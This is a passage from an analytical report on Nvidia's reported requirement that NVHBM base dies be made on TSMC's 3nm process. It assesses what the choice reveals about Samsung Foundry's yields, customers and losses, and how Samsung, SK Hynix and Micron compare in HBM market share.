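Large customers have nevertheless used two foundries for one product. In 2015 both Samsung and TSMC made the A9 processor for Apple's iPhone 6s. Some owners reported large differences in battery life, but Apple said the difference in actual use was only 2 to 3 per cent. The case shows that a second version is possible if the customer will pay for it. It also suggests that two versions can perform almost equally in ordinary use, although a phone processor doesn't have to work under a hot stack of DRAM.

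### The work for one process and for three

The table compares the work for one base-die design that all three memory makers use. It assumes that each maker uses only one process.

| Work | One process | Two processes | Three processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic description of the controller | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Controller layout, SRAM and timing checks | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| PHY design and test chip | 1 | 2 | 3 |
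| Layouts to match the makers' core dies | Up to 3 | Up to 3 | 3 |
| Mask sets | 1 to 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Qualification of finished stacks | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A common process saves most on the controller and the PHY, but it may not produce identical base dies, because each die also has to connect to the core dies above it. Patel and colleagues describe the via layout as proprietary and as one of the main differences between the memory makers' products. SK Hynix, for example, spread the power vias in its HBM3E around the whole die instead of keeping them in two groups, which increased their number almost sixfold. Unless the three companies agree on a common via pattern for NVHBM, TSMC might have to make three base dies that share a controller and PHY but have different connections to the DRAM.

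Nvidia would also still have to qualify three finished stacks. The makers use different assembly methods, and their DRAM differs even within one generation, because "1c" is a class of process and each company develops its own. The reported request for 1c core dies would narrow these differences but not remove them. Validation would still be somewhat easier, because if a stack failed a test, engineers could compare it with two others containing the same controller and PHY, and would have fewer possible causes to investigate.

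A possible backup at Samsung Foundry would reduce this saving. If Samsung made one version with TSMC and another on its own 2nm process, Nvidia would have to qualify four stacks and maintain two PHYs. The work would also have to start long before any shortage. GUC's schedule suggests Samsung would need a finished PHY design about a year before it could complete validation.

Hsiao mentioned a report in September that SK Hynix was considering Intel as a base-die manufacturer alongside TSMC, which could create a similar complication. Hsiao questioned the assumption that a second source is automatically cheaper. A second foundry may quote a lower price per wafer, but the savings have to cover the cost of the extra design, masks and testing.

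### What TSMC offers

TSMC had planned to make HBM base dies well before Nvidia announced NVHBM. AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes* reported in May 2024 that TSMC was preparing two processes for HBM4, a cheaper 12nm one and a 5nm one that would fit more logic and use less power. TSMC then named Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix as partners in integrating HBM4. Tom's Hardware explains that this early cooperation was partly meant to make the memory work with CoWoS packaging, so it didn't require Samsung to buy base dies.

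TrendForce's *TSMC Unveils Custom C-HBM4E Details* (2025) gives separate figures for the N12 and N3P base dies, from a TSMC presentation in Amsterdam in November 2025:

| Base die | Process | Operating voltage | Claimed energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | DRAM process | 1.1 V | Baseline |
| HBM4 | TSMC N12 | 0.8 V | About 1.5 times |
| Custom HBM4E | TSMC N3P | 0.75 V | 2 times |

If both claims use the same baseline, N3P needs 25 per cent less energy than N12 for the same work (1 − 1.5 ÷ 2). The lower voltage explains about half of that, because switching energy rises roughly with the square of the voltage, and (0.75 ÷ 0.8)² is 0.88, a saving of 12 per cent. Smaller circuits and other improvements would have to provide the rest. In its coverage of a TSMC event the same year, SemiWiki reported that N12 base dies have 1.5 times the bandwidth and 1.5 times the efficiency of HBM3E's.

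These numbers support using N3P instead of N12, but they include no comparison with Samsung's 4nm process, whose base die already runs its interface at the same 0.75 volts.

Whether a base die uses 3nm depends on the product as well as the generation. Tom's Hardware expects that standard HBM4E can reuse HBM4 base dies, although some makers may move to 5nm or 3nm. TrendForce cites a Korean report that SK Hynix would use TSMC's 12nm process for mainstream products and 3nm for premium designs, including those for Nvidia's leading GPUs. Nvidia's reported request is consistent with this split, which had appeared in the press nine months before the NVHBM announcement.

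*HBM4E und HBM5* (Schilling, 2026) reports that TSMC gave more detail in November 2026 on how it will manufacture base dies for HBM4E and HBM5. Micron told investors that TSMC will make the base dies for both Micron's standard and custom HBM4E, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC reportedly set to take over base-die production in HBM4E generation*.

TSMC already makes Nvidia's processors and packages them with memory, which gives Nvidia another reason to prefer it. According to a report carried by TechPowerUp, TSMC had reserved for Nvidia 70 per cent of its 2025 capacity in CoWoS-L, one version of that packaging. If TSMC makes both the processor and the base die, Nvidia can develop the two ends of the NVHBM link with the same foundry's models and tools, and possibly reuse much of one PHY design. It can also test the two chips together in the package it will sell.

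According to 陳 (2026), in *NVIDIA輝達NVHBM系列 2*, TSMC would make the base-die wafers and send them to the memory maker, which would stack and test the DRAM. The finished stacks would then return to TSMC for packaging with the processor. 陳 wrote this in September about SK Hynix, without naming sources, but Samsung's stacks would presumably follow the same route.

陳's technical argument for TSMC is weaker. 陳 claims that the memory makers' older processes can't fit the controller and that a TSMC base die would better match the processor's thermal expansion. But Yogananda and Li's controller is small even on a 14nm process, and a die's expansion depends mainly on its silicon, which is the same material at every foundry. Neither claim explains why Samsung's 4nm or 2nm process would be unsuitable.

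### Nvidia's commercial interest

Nvidia could also want more control over an expensive part of its products. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) relays a forecast that the average price of HBM will rise from $1.67 per gigabit to $3.70 in 2027. HBM4 would cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit. A stack with twelve 24-gigabit core dies holds 288 gigabits, so it would cost about $860 to $1,580. The eight stacks in an accelerator would cost roughly $7,000 to $12,700.

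A customer can enter this market through the base die. *HBM Base Die, Explained* (Sean, 2026) describes the foundry wafer as a second invoice, separate from the one for the DRAM. When a memory maker designs and produces the base die itself, it can use the die to distinguish its product and charges for the complete stack. If Nvidia designs the controller and names the foundry, the memory maker mainly contributes DRAM, stacking and testing. Nvidia can then compare the three suppliers' offers more directly and move orders between them with less engineering work.

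陳 argues that this will make it harder for the memory makers to charge a premium. That could happen in a market with spare capacity, but HBM is now in short supply and Samsung has already sold its entire 2027 output. A supplier with no unsold stacks has little reason to cut its price just because a competitor's stack would also fit. For the next year or so, interchangeable stacks would help Nvidia more with supply than with price, because it could use whatever each of the three companies could produce.

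A recent rumour about TSMC is poor evidence that Nvidia wants to replace its three memory suppliers, and the NVHBM request still depends on all of them for the DRAM. In November The Information reported that TSMC had begun planning to make 3D DRAM, a possible future kind of memory. TechNode's *TSMC reaffirms logic foundry focus after report on 3D DRAM plans* (2026) reported TSMC's response that it remained focused on logic chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC denies exploring 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request* reported that TSMC specifically denied Nvidia's supposed role.

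### Dependence on TSMC's 3nm capacity

Under this arrangement, every NVHBM stack would depend on 3nm wafers from one foundry. In its 2025 annual report, TSMC says its 3nm technology was in its fourth year of volume production, for smartphone chips as well as high-performance computing. Base dies would compete with these products for production capacity. Shilov (2026), in *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, calls TSMC's current expansion unprecedented, but new factories take years to build and equip.

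A rough calculation shows how many wafers NVHBM might need. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *A*, a common approximation is:

dies per wafer ≈ π(*d* ÷ 2)² ÷ *A* − π*d* ÷ √(2*A*)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The number of wafers for a million stacks is then:

wafers = 1,000,000 ÷ (dies per wafer × base-die yield × stacking yield)

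Nvidia has not published the area of its base die. At the density Patel and colleagues give for SK Hynix's HBM3, 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, a 16-gigabit core die would measure about 100 square millimetres. The base die has to support the whole stack, so it should be at least about as large as a core die. NVHBM's core dies are three generations newer and may be bigger, so the table also includes a base die of 150 square millimetres.

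A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 640 dies of 100 square millimetres, or 417 of 150. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* describes N3P's yield as comparable to N3E's but gives no percentage. The table assumes yields of 80 and 60 per cent for the base die. It also assumes a stacking yield of 89 per cent, based on twelve bonds that each succeed 99 per cent of the time.

| Base-die area | Wafers per million stacks at 80% yield | Wafers per million stacks at 60% yield |
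|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² | About 2,200 | About 2,900 |
| 150 mm² | About 3,400 | About 4,500 |

A million stacks would supply 125,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. Future packages will need more stacks. TSMC (2026) plans to produce a CoWoS package in 2028 that holds about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. The 20 base dies would occupy 2,000 to 3,000 square millimetres of silicon, as much as two to three and a half of the largest processor dies that standard lithography machines can print (about 858 square millimetres each).

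The silicon in a base die would be cheap compared with the stack. Assuming for illustration that a 3nm wafer costs 20,000 dollars and 80 per cent of dies are good, each good base die would cost about 40 dollars at 100 square millimetres, or 60 dollars at 150. These amounts exclude design, testing and any payment to Nvidia. A shortage would be much more expensive, because one missing base die could delay the sale of both a stack worth around a thousand dollars and the accelerator that needed it.

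Nvidia may accept this risk because it already depends on TSMC. An earthquake or a power failure that stopped TSMC's factories would stop Nvidia's processors too, leaving base dies from Samsung with no processors to connect to. A second base-die source would help more in an ordinary shortage, when TSMC could make enough processors but not enough base dies. Samsung is reportedly considering its own foundry for that case. The pressure on 3nm may also ease as customers move to TSMC's 2nm process, which entered volume production in 2025.

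### Which motive explains the request

The engineering and commercial explanations overlap, since stacks that need less separate validation are also easier to swap for one another. Nvidia has publicly described NVHBM as standardising the implementation across suppliers, which fits both explanations. The two differ in how well they explain the choice of a single foundry.

Nvidia would own the controller wherever the base die was made, so it could gain most of the commercial control without asking Samsung to use TSMC. The commercial motive mainly explains why Nvidia wants its own controller in the memory at all. A better reason to insist on one process is that the PHY has to be redesigned and tested for each one. TSMC was the obvious choice because it already had agreements with SK Hynix and Micron and makes Nvidia's own chips.

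This conclusion is an inference from how chip design works and from the suppliers' existing arrangements. Nvidia has not published measurements of the same base die made at different foundries, so the size of the performance difference is unknown. Nor has it disclosed whether it tested a Samsung version. Doubts about Samsung Foundry's yields on advanced processes could have influenced the decision as much as the wish for consistency did.

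## What the choice shows about Samsung Foundry

The October report that Samsung's own memory business chose TSMC shows that Samsung's foundry is uncompetitive only if Samsung was free to choose, it chose on the quality of the process, and what holds for one small die holds for the whole foundry. 陳 had come close to calling the foundry uncompetitive in September, writing that TSMC base dies would shut Samsung Foundry out of NVHBM and end Samsung's strategy of selling memory, manufacturing and packaging together.

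### Who made the choice

Samsung was probably not free to choose. Nvidia reportedly set the same condition for all three suppliers, so Samsung had to either accept TSMC's process or give up the order. By the rough figures given earlier, a 3nm base die costs $40 to $60 and a finished stack sells for about $860 to $1,580. By refusing, Samsung's memory business would have lost at least 14 times as much revenue per stack as its foundry lost when Samsung accepted. A company with an excellent foundry would have accepted too, so Samsung's acceptance is almost no evidence of how good its own process is.

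Nvidia's decision is better evidence, because Nvidia could in principle have chosen Samsung's process as the common one. But SK Hynix and Micron would then have had to buy an essential part from their largest competitor in memory and share production plans with it. TSMC sells no memory, so all three suppliers would have found it easier to accept even if the two foundries were equally good.

Suppose Nvidia would pick TSMC 95 times in 100 if Samsung's process were uncompetitive, and 80 times in 100 if it were competitive. Someone who began with even odds that the process was uncompetitive should then raise that chance to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or 54 per cent, on learning that Nvidia picked TSMC. The exact figure depends on the numbers assumed, but the shift stays small as long as Nvidia had good reasons to prefer TSMC anyway.

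Nvidia's refusal to allow Samsung's process for NVHBM counts more heavily against the foundry, because Nvidia does allow it for HBM4. There, it accepts stacks with Samsung's 4nm base dies alongside SK Hynix's, which use a TSMC process. A foundry with a clear technical lead might have persuaded Nvidia to allow both processes again. Nvidia may have refused because of the cost of designing its controller and PHY twice, but Samsung evidently had no advantage large enough to outweigh that cost.

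黃 concludes from the decision that large AI customers now have more influence over which processes their suppliers use. This fits the reported facts better than reading the decision as a verdict on Samsung Foundry, whose own record is a better guide to its quality.

### Gate-all-around and fin transistors

Samsung's recent difficulties began with an ambitious change to the transistor. A transistor is a switch in which a gate controls the current through a strip of silicon called the channel. As the channel gets shorter, the gate loses control of the silicon farthest from it, and current leaks through when the switch should be off. Surrounding more of the channel with the gate reduces this leakage.

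TSMC's 3nm process uses FinFET transistors, whose gate leaves the bottom of the fin uncovered. Samsung's gate-all-around transistor replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, so that the gate can surround each one completely.

The sheets also give designers finer control. The current a transistor can carry depends on how much channel surface the gate touches, measured across the direction of the current:

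- FinFET: number of fins × (2 × fin height + fin thickness)
- Gate-all-around: number of sheets × 2 × (sheet width + sheet thickness)

With fins 50 nanometres high and 6 thick, one fin provides 106 nanometres of effective channel width and two provide 212. A designer who needs 180 has to use two fins and waste some power. With three stacked sheets, each 5 nanometres thick, the designer can get exactly 180 by making the sheets 25 nanometres wide. These dimensions are illustrative, but in every FinFET process a designer can only add whole fins.

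Gate-all-around transistors are harder to make. The manufacturer proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium on the wafer.
2. It etches the layers into narrow stacks and forms the electrical contacts at either end.
3. It dissolves the silicon-germanium, which leaves the silicon sheets suspended between the contacts.
4. It fills the gaps between the sheets, each only about 10 nanometres high, with a thin insulator and the metal of the gate.

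The third and fourth steps have no equivalent in a FinFET process, and an error in either can ruin the transistor. TSMC delayed the change until its 2nm generation and made its 3nm chips with FinFETs, which it had been producing for years.

### The history of Samsung's 3nm process

Samsung announced on 30 June 2022 that it had begun initial production of 3nm gate-all-around chips, about six months before TSMC started volume production at 3nm. Compared with its own 5nm process, Samsung claimed that the 3nm process used up to 45 per cent less power, performed 23 per cent better and took up 16 per cent less area.

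Being first to 3nm brought Samsung few outside customers. In 2023 TechInsights found a chip made with the process in a bitcoin-mining machine from the Chinese company MicroBT. Mining chips suit an immature process because they are small and repeat one simple circuit many times. Most of the later 3nm chips that reached shops were Samsung's own designs, including a smartwatch processor in 2024 and a phone processor, the Exynos 2500, in 2025.

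The Exynos 2500 is a better example of Samsung rejecting its own foundry. Korean media had expected the chip in the Galaxy S25 phones of January 2025. Samsung instead used a Qualcomm processor made by TSMC in every model, and the Exynos 2500 first appeared in a folding phone that July. No customer had required Samsung's phone business to use TSMC. Qualcomm's chip may also have had a better design, but Korean reports at the time blamed low yields at Samsung.

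Samsung has not published its 3nm yields. The figures below come from brokers and press reports and predate late 2026.

| Date of the reports | Process | Reported yield |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Samsung 3nm, first generation | About 60% |
| 2024 | Samsung 3nm, second generation | About 20% |
| Mid-2025 | Samsung 3nm | About 50% |
| Mid-2025 | TSMC 3nm | Above 90% |
| Late 2025 | Samsung 2nm | About 50 to 60% |

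The apparent fall from 60 to 20 per cent need not mean that the process got worse, because the chips were different. A common approximation relates yield to the area of the chip *A* and the density of fatal defects *D*:

yield ≈ e^(−*A* × *D*)

Doubling a die's area squares its yield. If 80 per cent of 100-square-millimetre dies work, only about 64 per cent of dies twice that size do. For an 800-square-millimetre AI processor, the yield is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, although designers can make many defective processors usable by switching off the faulty parts. The yield of a small mining chip is therefore a poor guide to the yield of a phone processor, and even less useful for a large accelerator.

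By the time Nvidia designed NVHBM, several large customers that knew Samsung's processes well had switched to TSMC. Nvidia made its 2020 generation of gaming processors on Samsung's 8nm process and moved the next one to TSMC. Qualcomm moved its leading phone chip from Samsung's 4nm process to TSMC's in 2022, and Google moved its Pixel phone processor from Samsung to TSMC's 3nm process in 2025.

This history also left Samsung with no equivalent of TSMC's N3P to offer for NVHBM. N3P combines 3nm density with familiar FinFET transistors. Samsung's most advanced FinFET process is 4nm, and its denser processes, including the 2nm process reportedly held in reserve for NVHBM, use newer gate-all-around transistors.

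### What Samsung told investors in October 2026

Samsung described a much stronger foundry on its earnings call of 29 October 2026. According to 권, Samsung said that the yield of its 4nm HBM4 base die was among the highest in the foundry's history, even though mass production was at an early stage.

That claim is good evidence that Samsung can make base dies, since it concerns the same kind of part that already ships to Nvidia. It is more limited evidence for anything else. Samsung gave no yield percentage, and the base die is smaller than an AI processor. Samsung's 4nm process also uses fin transistors, which the company has made for about a decade, so a high yield there doesn't show that Samsung has solved the problems of gate-all-around production.

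Kang Seok-chae, an executive vice president at Samsung's foundry, said it had won 2nm projects in the third quarter from a large cloud company and from other AI and high-performance computing customers (김 and 이, 2026, *삼성전자 “파운드리 2나노 수주 과제 전년 대비 2배 이상 증가”*). Samsung expects to win more than twice as many 2nm projects in 2026 as in 2025, though wafer volume and revenue may not double with the number of projects. Kang also said the foundry was still working to stabilise 2nm yields.

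권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*, quotes Kang's forecast that in 2027 demand will greatly exceed capacity in every process at 8nm and below, with utilisation above 100 per cent. Samsung plans to add capacity at 8nm, 4nm and 2nm. It expects AI chips for American customers and memory-related demand to increase 4nm sales. It also expects a large customer's new 2nm product to enter mass production in the second half of the year.

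Full factories would be a large change for Samsung's foundry, which had struggled to find customers, but they wouldn't show that it has caught up with TSMC, because customers who can't get enough wafers from their first choice go to the next one. Lee (2026), in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*, reported in December that Amazon and Google were considering Samsung because of a shortage at TSMC. Orders won this way depend partly on the shortage lasting, unless Samsung's yields are good enough for the customers to stay.

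Kang forecast that high-performance computing, which includes AI processors, would provide more than half of foundry revenue in 2027. Samsung has also agreed with some customers to develop test chips on its next process, 1.4nm, though this commits those customers to little.

Much of the planned growth depends on a new factory in Taylor, Texas. Samsung announced it in 2021 and originally aimed to start production in 2024. In its third-quarter 2025 results, Samsung (2025) promised to begin operations there in 2026. By the October 2026 call, the clean room was running and equipment was arriving, according to 권. The factory had therefore started up but was not yet producing chips in large volumes. Samsung told investors that it was also considering further factories, but gave no place or date.

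### Losses and market share

The foundry's sales and profitability improved considerably from the second quarter to the third, helped by HBM4 base dies and other advanced chips. *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* (Baburajan, 2026) reports that Samsung expects double-digit revenue growth in the fourth quarter as well.

Even if the foundry's profitability has improved, it may still be losing money. Samsung doesn't publish separate profits for the foundry or for System LSI, the business that designs its processors and image sensors. 정 (2026) concluded in *'반도체의 힘' 삼성전자, 영업익 99% 책임…스마트폰·가전 적자 '극과 극'* that outsiders therefore can't tell whether the foundry has returned to profit. According to 권, brokers estimate that both businesses were still losing money in the third quarter.

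HardverFokusz.hu's *Saját NVHBM memóriát fejleszt az NVIDIA* (2026) puts the foundry's loss at 6.74 trillion won for 2025 and an expected 3.92 trillion for 2026. It names no source for these numbers, so they are only a rough guide. If they are right, the loss will shrink by about 42 per cent in a year. This trend agrees with Samsung's earlier statements, reported in Financial News' *Samsung Electronics* (2025), that the foundry had narrowed its losses considerably in the third quarter of 2025.

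Samsung can easily afford the foundry's remaining loss of 3.92 trillion won. Its semiconductor division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, almost all of it from memory, and at that rate it earns the amount of the loss in less than four days. Samsung therefore had no financial reason to risk memory sales to help its foundry, but it can keep investing in the foundry for years.

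Samsung's foundry business remains far smaller than TSMC's. TrendForce put TSMC's share of foundry revenue at about 71 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and Samsung's at 6.8 per cent. Samsung's accounts allow a rough check on whether this has changed in 2026. Its semiconductor division had revenue of 147.1 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, of which memory provided 140.7 trillion. That leaves about 6.4 trillion won for the foundry and System LSI together, or 4.6 billion dollars at an assumed 1,400 won to the dollar.

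TSMC's revenue was about $33 billion a year earlier and has grown since. 이데일리's *TSMC, 3분기도 사상 최대 실적…삼성 파운드리 추격 과제는* (2026) reported another record quarter for TSMC, with a growing contribution from 2nm. So Samsung Foundry's published revenue is at most about a seventh of TSMC's, even with System LSI included.

The same subtraction for the third quarter of 2025 also gives 6.4 trillion won (33.1 − 26.7). The foundry may have grown while System LSI shrank. The foundry also sells its HBM4 base dies to Samsung's own memory division, and the division's total may not include these internal sales. In either case, the accounts do not yet show the rise in outside sales that the new orders should eventually bring.

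### Customers for 2nm and 4nm

Tesla is the most important confirmed customer. In July 2025 Samsung disclosed a contract worth about $16.5 billion through the end of 2033, or almost $2 billion a year, and Tesla CEO Elon Musk said the Taylor factory would make Tesla's AI6 chip. TrendForce's *Samsung 3Q Profit Hits 3-Year High on Memory, Foundry* (2025) cites a report that Samsung would also make the earlier AI5 chip at Taylor on 2nm. Tesla may be the large customer whose 2nm product enters production in the second half of 2027, but Samsung didn't name that customer.

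Nvidia uses Samsung's 4nm process for one AI product. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that Samsung was manufacturing the Groq 3, a chip for running AI models that stores data in on-chip SRAM instead of HBM. The start-up Groq chose Samsung's 4nm process in 2023, before Nvidia licensed Groq's technology, so Nvidia largely inherited the choice. Still, Nvidia kept the design at Samsung and put its name on the chip, so it can't regard Samsung Foundry as unfit for AI chips in general. On the October call, Samsung said it would begin full production of a 4nm neural processing unit for a large customer in the fourth quarter. That unit may be the Groq 3.

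In *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*, Constantin (2026) reported on 2 July 2026 that Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, was in early talks with Samsung and had not settled on a design. Twelve days later, in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer*, Zafar (2026) relayed a report that Samsung had secured the contract. In August, in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, Martindale (2026) still referred to Samsung only as the reported manufacturer.

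The most detailed account, HardverFokusz.hu's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (8 October 2026), describes an accelerator that the American chip company Broadcom is designing for Samsung's first 2nm process. The chip would have 192 or 288 gigabytes of HBM3E and a power limit of 1,300 watts. Samsung would package it in South Korea with I-Cube, its counterpart to TSMC's CoWoS. The initial plan is for about 200,000 chips.

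If the account is right, Anthropic would be buying manufacturing and packaging together, much as Samsung's strategy intends. The first order would not repair the foundry's finances, although Zafar's sources expect the contract to help reverse its deficit. If each chip contains one 800-square-millimetre die, about 65 dies fit on a wafer. At a 50 per cent yield, 200,000 chips would need around 6,200 wafers, worth about 120 million dollars at an assumed 20,000 dollars each. The expected loss for 2026 is about 2.8 billion dollars, and only much larger follow-up orders could close that gap.

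| Customer | Product | Samsung process | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung memory division | HBM4 base die | 4nm | In mass production |
| Samsung System LSI | Exynos 2700 phone processor | 2nm, second generation | Production planned for the fourth quarter |
| Nvidia | Groq 3 | 4nm | Nvidia has named Samsung as manufacturer |
| Tesla | AI6 | 2nm | Under contract |
| Anthropic | AI accelerator | 2nm | Reported |
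| Unnamed cloud company | High-performance chip | 2nm | Order announced by Samsung |
| Amazon and Google | Not specified | 2nm | Reportedly considering Samsung |

Samsung Foundry can win some demanding work, particularly while TSMC is short of capacity, but those wins don't show that it matches TSMC at 2nm. The AI accelerators that would test its yields on large dies are not yet in volume production, and some of its most certain business still comes from other parts of Samsung.

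### What the foundry loses with NVHBM

The direct loss of revenue looks small. Samsung's foundry would lose 44 to 90 million dollars in sales for every million NVHBM stacks that Samsung builds on TSMC dies, assuming the earlier estimate of 2,200 to 4,500 wafers per million stacks and a price of 20,000 dollars a wafer. Tesla's contract is worth more than 20 times as much in an average year. If Samsung's lines really are full in 2027, the foundry could sell the same capacity to another customer and lose almost no revenue.

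The loss could grow if Nvidia moves its own processors to custom HBM in 2028 and keeps the TSMC requirement. HBM4 base dies helped drive Samsung Foundry's recent improvement, and Nvidia buys many of the stacks that contain them, so the foundry would then lose part of an established business.

Damage to the foundry's reputation is harder to measure. Other companies that want custom base dies will see a TSMC version in use with DRAM from all three memory makers, and Samsung will have to explain why they should choose differently. But the news has not visibly driven customers away. Lee reported Amazon's and Google's interest about six weeks after the NVHBM story appeared. Companies choosing a foundry can also examine test chips and yield data under confidentiality agreements, and they learn far more from these than from another customer's sourcing decision. Among those companies, the Galaxy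 S25 episode and the 3nm yields probably hurt the foundry's reputation more than NVHBM will.

The most lasting harm to Samsung Foundry may be lost experience. Foundry engineers improve a process by making a product in volume, tracing the faults in failed dies and adjusting the equipment or the design. On NVHBM, TSMC's engineers would do this work. Samsung's memory engineers would learn how to stack and test DRAM on a base die with a built-in controller, but its foundry would not get the production data.

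Samsung has other ways to gain some of this experience. Kang said the foundry would focus on developing next-generation base dies for AI memory, and Samsung reportedly plans to make its HBM5 base dies on 2nm. Samsung could also gain experience with memory controllers by making custom HBM for other customers, if they want the controller in the base die and let Samsung manufacture it.

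## How a shared base die changes the contest with SK Hynix and Micron

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron each took a different approach to the HBM4 base die, as Wang (2026) noted in *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron's diverging approach to HBM4 base dies*. Nvidia's reported request would replace these with a single approach for NVHBM.

| Maker | Who makes its HBM4 base die | Base-die process | DRAM process of the core dies |
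|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Samsung Foundry | 4nm logic | 1c |
| SK Hynix | TSMC | 12nm logic, reportedly | 1b |
| Micron | Micron | In-house memory process | 1b (Micron's name is 1-beta) |

SK Hynix and Micron had already used the 1b DRAM process for HBM3E, so they had experience making it in volume. Samsung had used 1a, one generation older, and went straight to 1c for HBM4. *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026) calls this a gamble. A newer process fits more data into the same area and helps with speed and power, but its yield is harder to stabilise. Samsung's HBM4 runs steadily at 11.7 gigabits per second per pin and can reach 13, compared with at most 9.6 for HBM3E.

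Both the 1c DRAM and the 4nm base die may contribute to that speed. With NVHBM, Samsung would keep only the advantage that comes from its DRAM.

### Samsung's fall and recovery

SK Hynix began supplying HBM3E in March 2024. Samsung had announced a 12-layer version the month before but could not get it through Nvidia's qualification. In May, press reports attributed the failure to heat and power consumption, which Samsung disputed. According to Wccftech's *the tables are turning for samsung in the hbm market*, reports that AMD had adopted Samsung's HBM3E came in the second quarter of 2025, and reports that Nvidia had accepted it came in the third. By then Samsung was about a year and a half behind SK Hynix.

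The delay was expensive. Samsung's share of HBM sales fell from 40 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 15 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives these shares of revenue since then:

| Quarter | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 15% | 64% | 21% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 23% | 56% | 21% |
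| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33% | 50% | 18% |

Samsung began shipping HBM4 in February 2026, and its share jumped the next quarter, partly because of problems at SK Hynix. In *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 권 (2026) cites TrendForce's June finding that SK Hynix had trouble aligning the data signals in its HBM4. This delayed customer approval and pushed full production into the third quarter, and SK Hynix moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM in the meantime. Nvidia also changed the production schedule for Rubin, the processor that uses HBM4.

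On its October earnings call, Samsung said that HBM4 revenue had more than tripled from the second quarter to the third and now made up 60 per cent of its HBM revenue. It had forecast the tripling in July. According to 권, Samsung also said it had sold all of its 2027 HBM supply at its target prices and was still receiving requests for more.

These statements also show that HBM4 revenue grew partly because Samsung moved customers from older HBM and partly because it sold more memory. The American investment firm Bernstein estimates Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion, up 33 per cent from about $6.5 billion. If 60 per cent of that came from HBM4, HBM4 revenue was $5.2 billion, compared with at most a third as much, or $1.7 billion, in the second quarter. Revenue from older HBM must then have fallen from at least $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion.

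### Whether Samsung has overtaken SK Hynix

Bernstein puts SK Hynix's third-quarter HBM revenue at $7.6 billion, which would make Samsung the largest HBM supplier for the first time in the current boom. It bases its estimates on export statistics for the Korean regions where the two companies make or package their HBM. These statistics are indirect evidence, because a company can export HBM in one quarter and book the sale in another. Exports from SK Hynix's regions almost doubled in September alone.

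Bernstein's estimates also start with Samsung much closer to SK Hynix than Counterpoint's do. Bernstein's growth rates imply that SK Hynix had second-quarter HBM revenue of about $6.8 billion, only 5 per cent more than Samsung. Counterpoint's market shares for the same quarter put SK Hynix about 50 per cent ahead.

Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's second-quarter shares gives a different result:

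- Samsung: 33 × 1.33 ≈ 44
- SK Hynix: 50 × 1.11 ≈ 56
- Micron, assuming no growth: 18

Samsung's share of the total is then about 37 per cent and SK Hynix's is 47. This fits Samsung's own, more modest claim that it had already met its target for the second half of the year, an HBM share equal to its share of the whole DRAM market. TrendForce puts that DRAM share at 37.8 per cent for the third quarter, as 박 (2026) reports in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. Samsung could therefore have met its target while still second to SK Hynix in HBM.

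Forecasts for 2027 narrowly favour Samsung. UBS expects it to ship 41 per cent of HBM bits and SK Hynix 39 per cent. Counterpoint's research director, MS Hwang, expects Samsung to regain first place that year because customers have responded well to its HBM4, according to 박 (2026) in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*.

How Nvidia divides its own orders is less clear. The only available estimate comes from a January 2026 TrendForce report, cited in Borecraft's *The HBM4E sampling race obscures who actually holds Rubin*, that SK Hynix would supply about two-thirds of Nvidia's HBM4. The report predates SK Hynix's delay, so the company's actual share in 2026 may be smaller. Total HBM sales are a poor substitute because they include other large customers, such as AMD, which bought almost all of its 12-layer HBM3E from Samsung in 2025, according to the Korean news site asiae.co.kr.

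### The reported qualification of HBM4E

Eleven days before the TSMC story, HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA-minősítést kapott a Samsung HBM4E memóriája* (2026) relayed a report in the Korean newspaper Hankyung that Samsung's 12-layer HBM4E had passed Nvidia's qualification in late September, as well as tests at several large cloud companies. The stack holds 48 gigabytes and combines 1c DRAM with Samsung's own 4nm base die.

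At the reported speed of 14 gigabits per second per pin, the stack's 2,048 data pins carry 3,584 gigabytes per second (2,048 × 14 ÷ 8), which matches the stated 3.6 terabytes. Samsung says the speed can rise to 16 gigabits per pin, or about 4.1 terabytes per second in total. That would put Samsung's stack level with the HBM4E that SK Hynix has previewed.

Samsung had not confirmed the result when the story appeared. Three weeks later, it said mass production will begin in the first half of 2027. That is consistent with a completed qualification, but Samsung could have planned the same date without one. *Samsung HBM4E prošao NVIDIA kvalifikaciju za AI GPU* (2026) adds that the Hankyung report covers only the qualification, not contracts or quantities.

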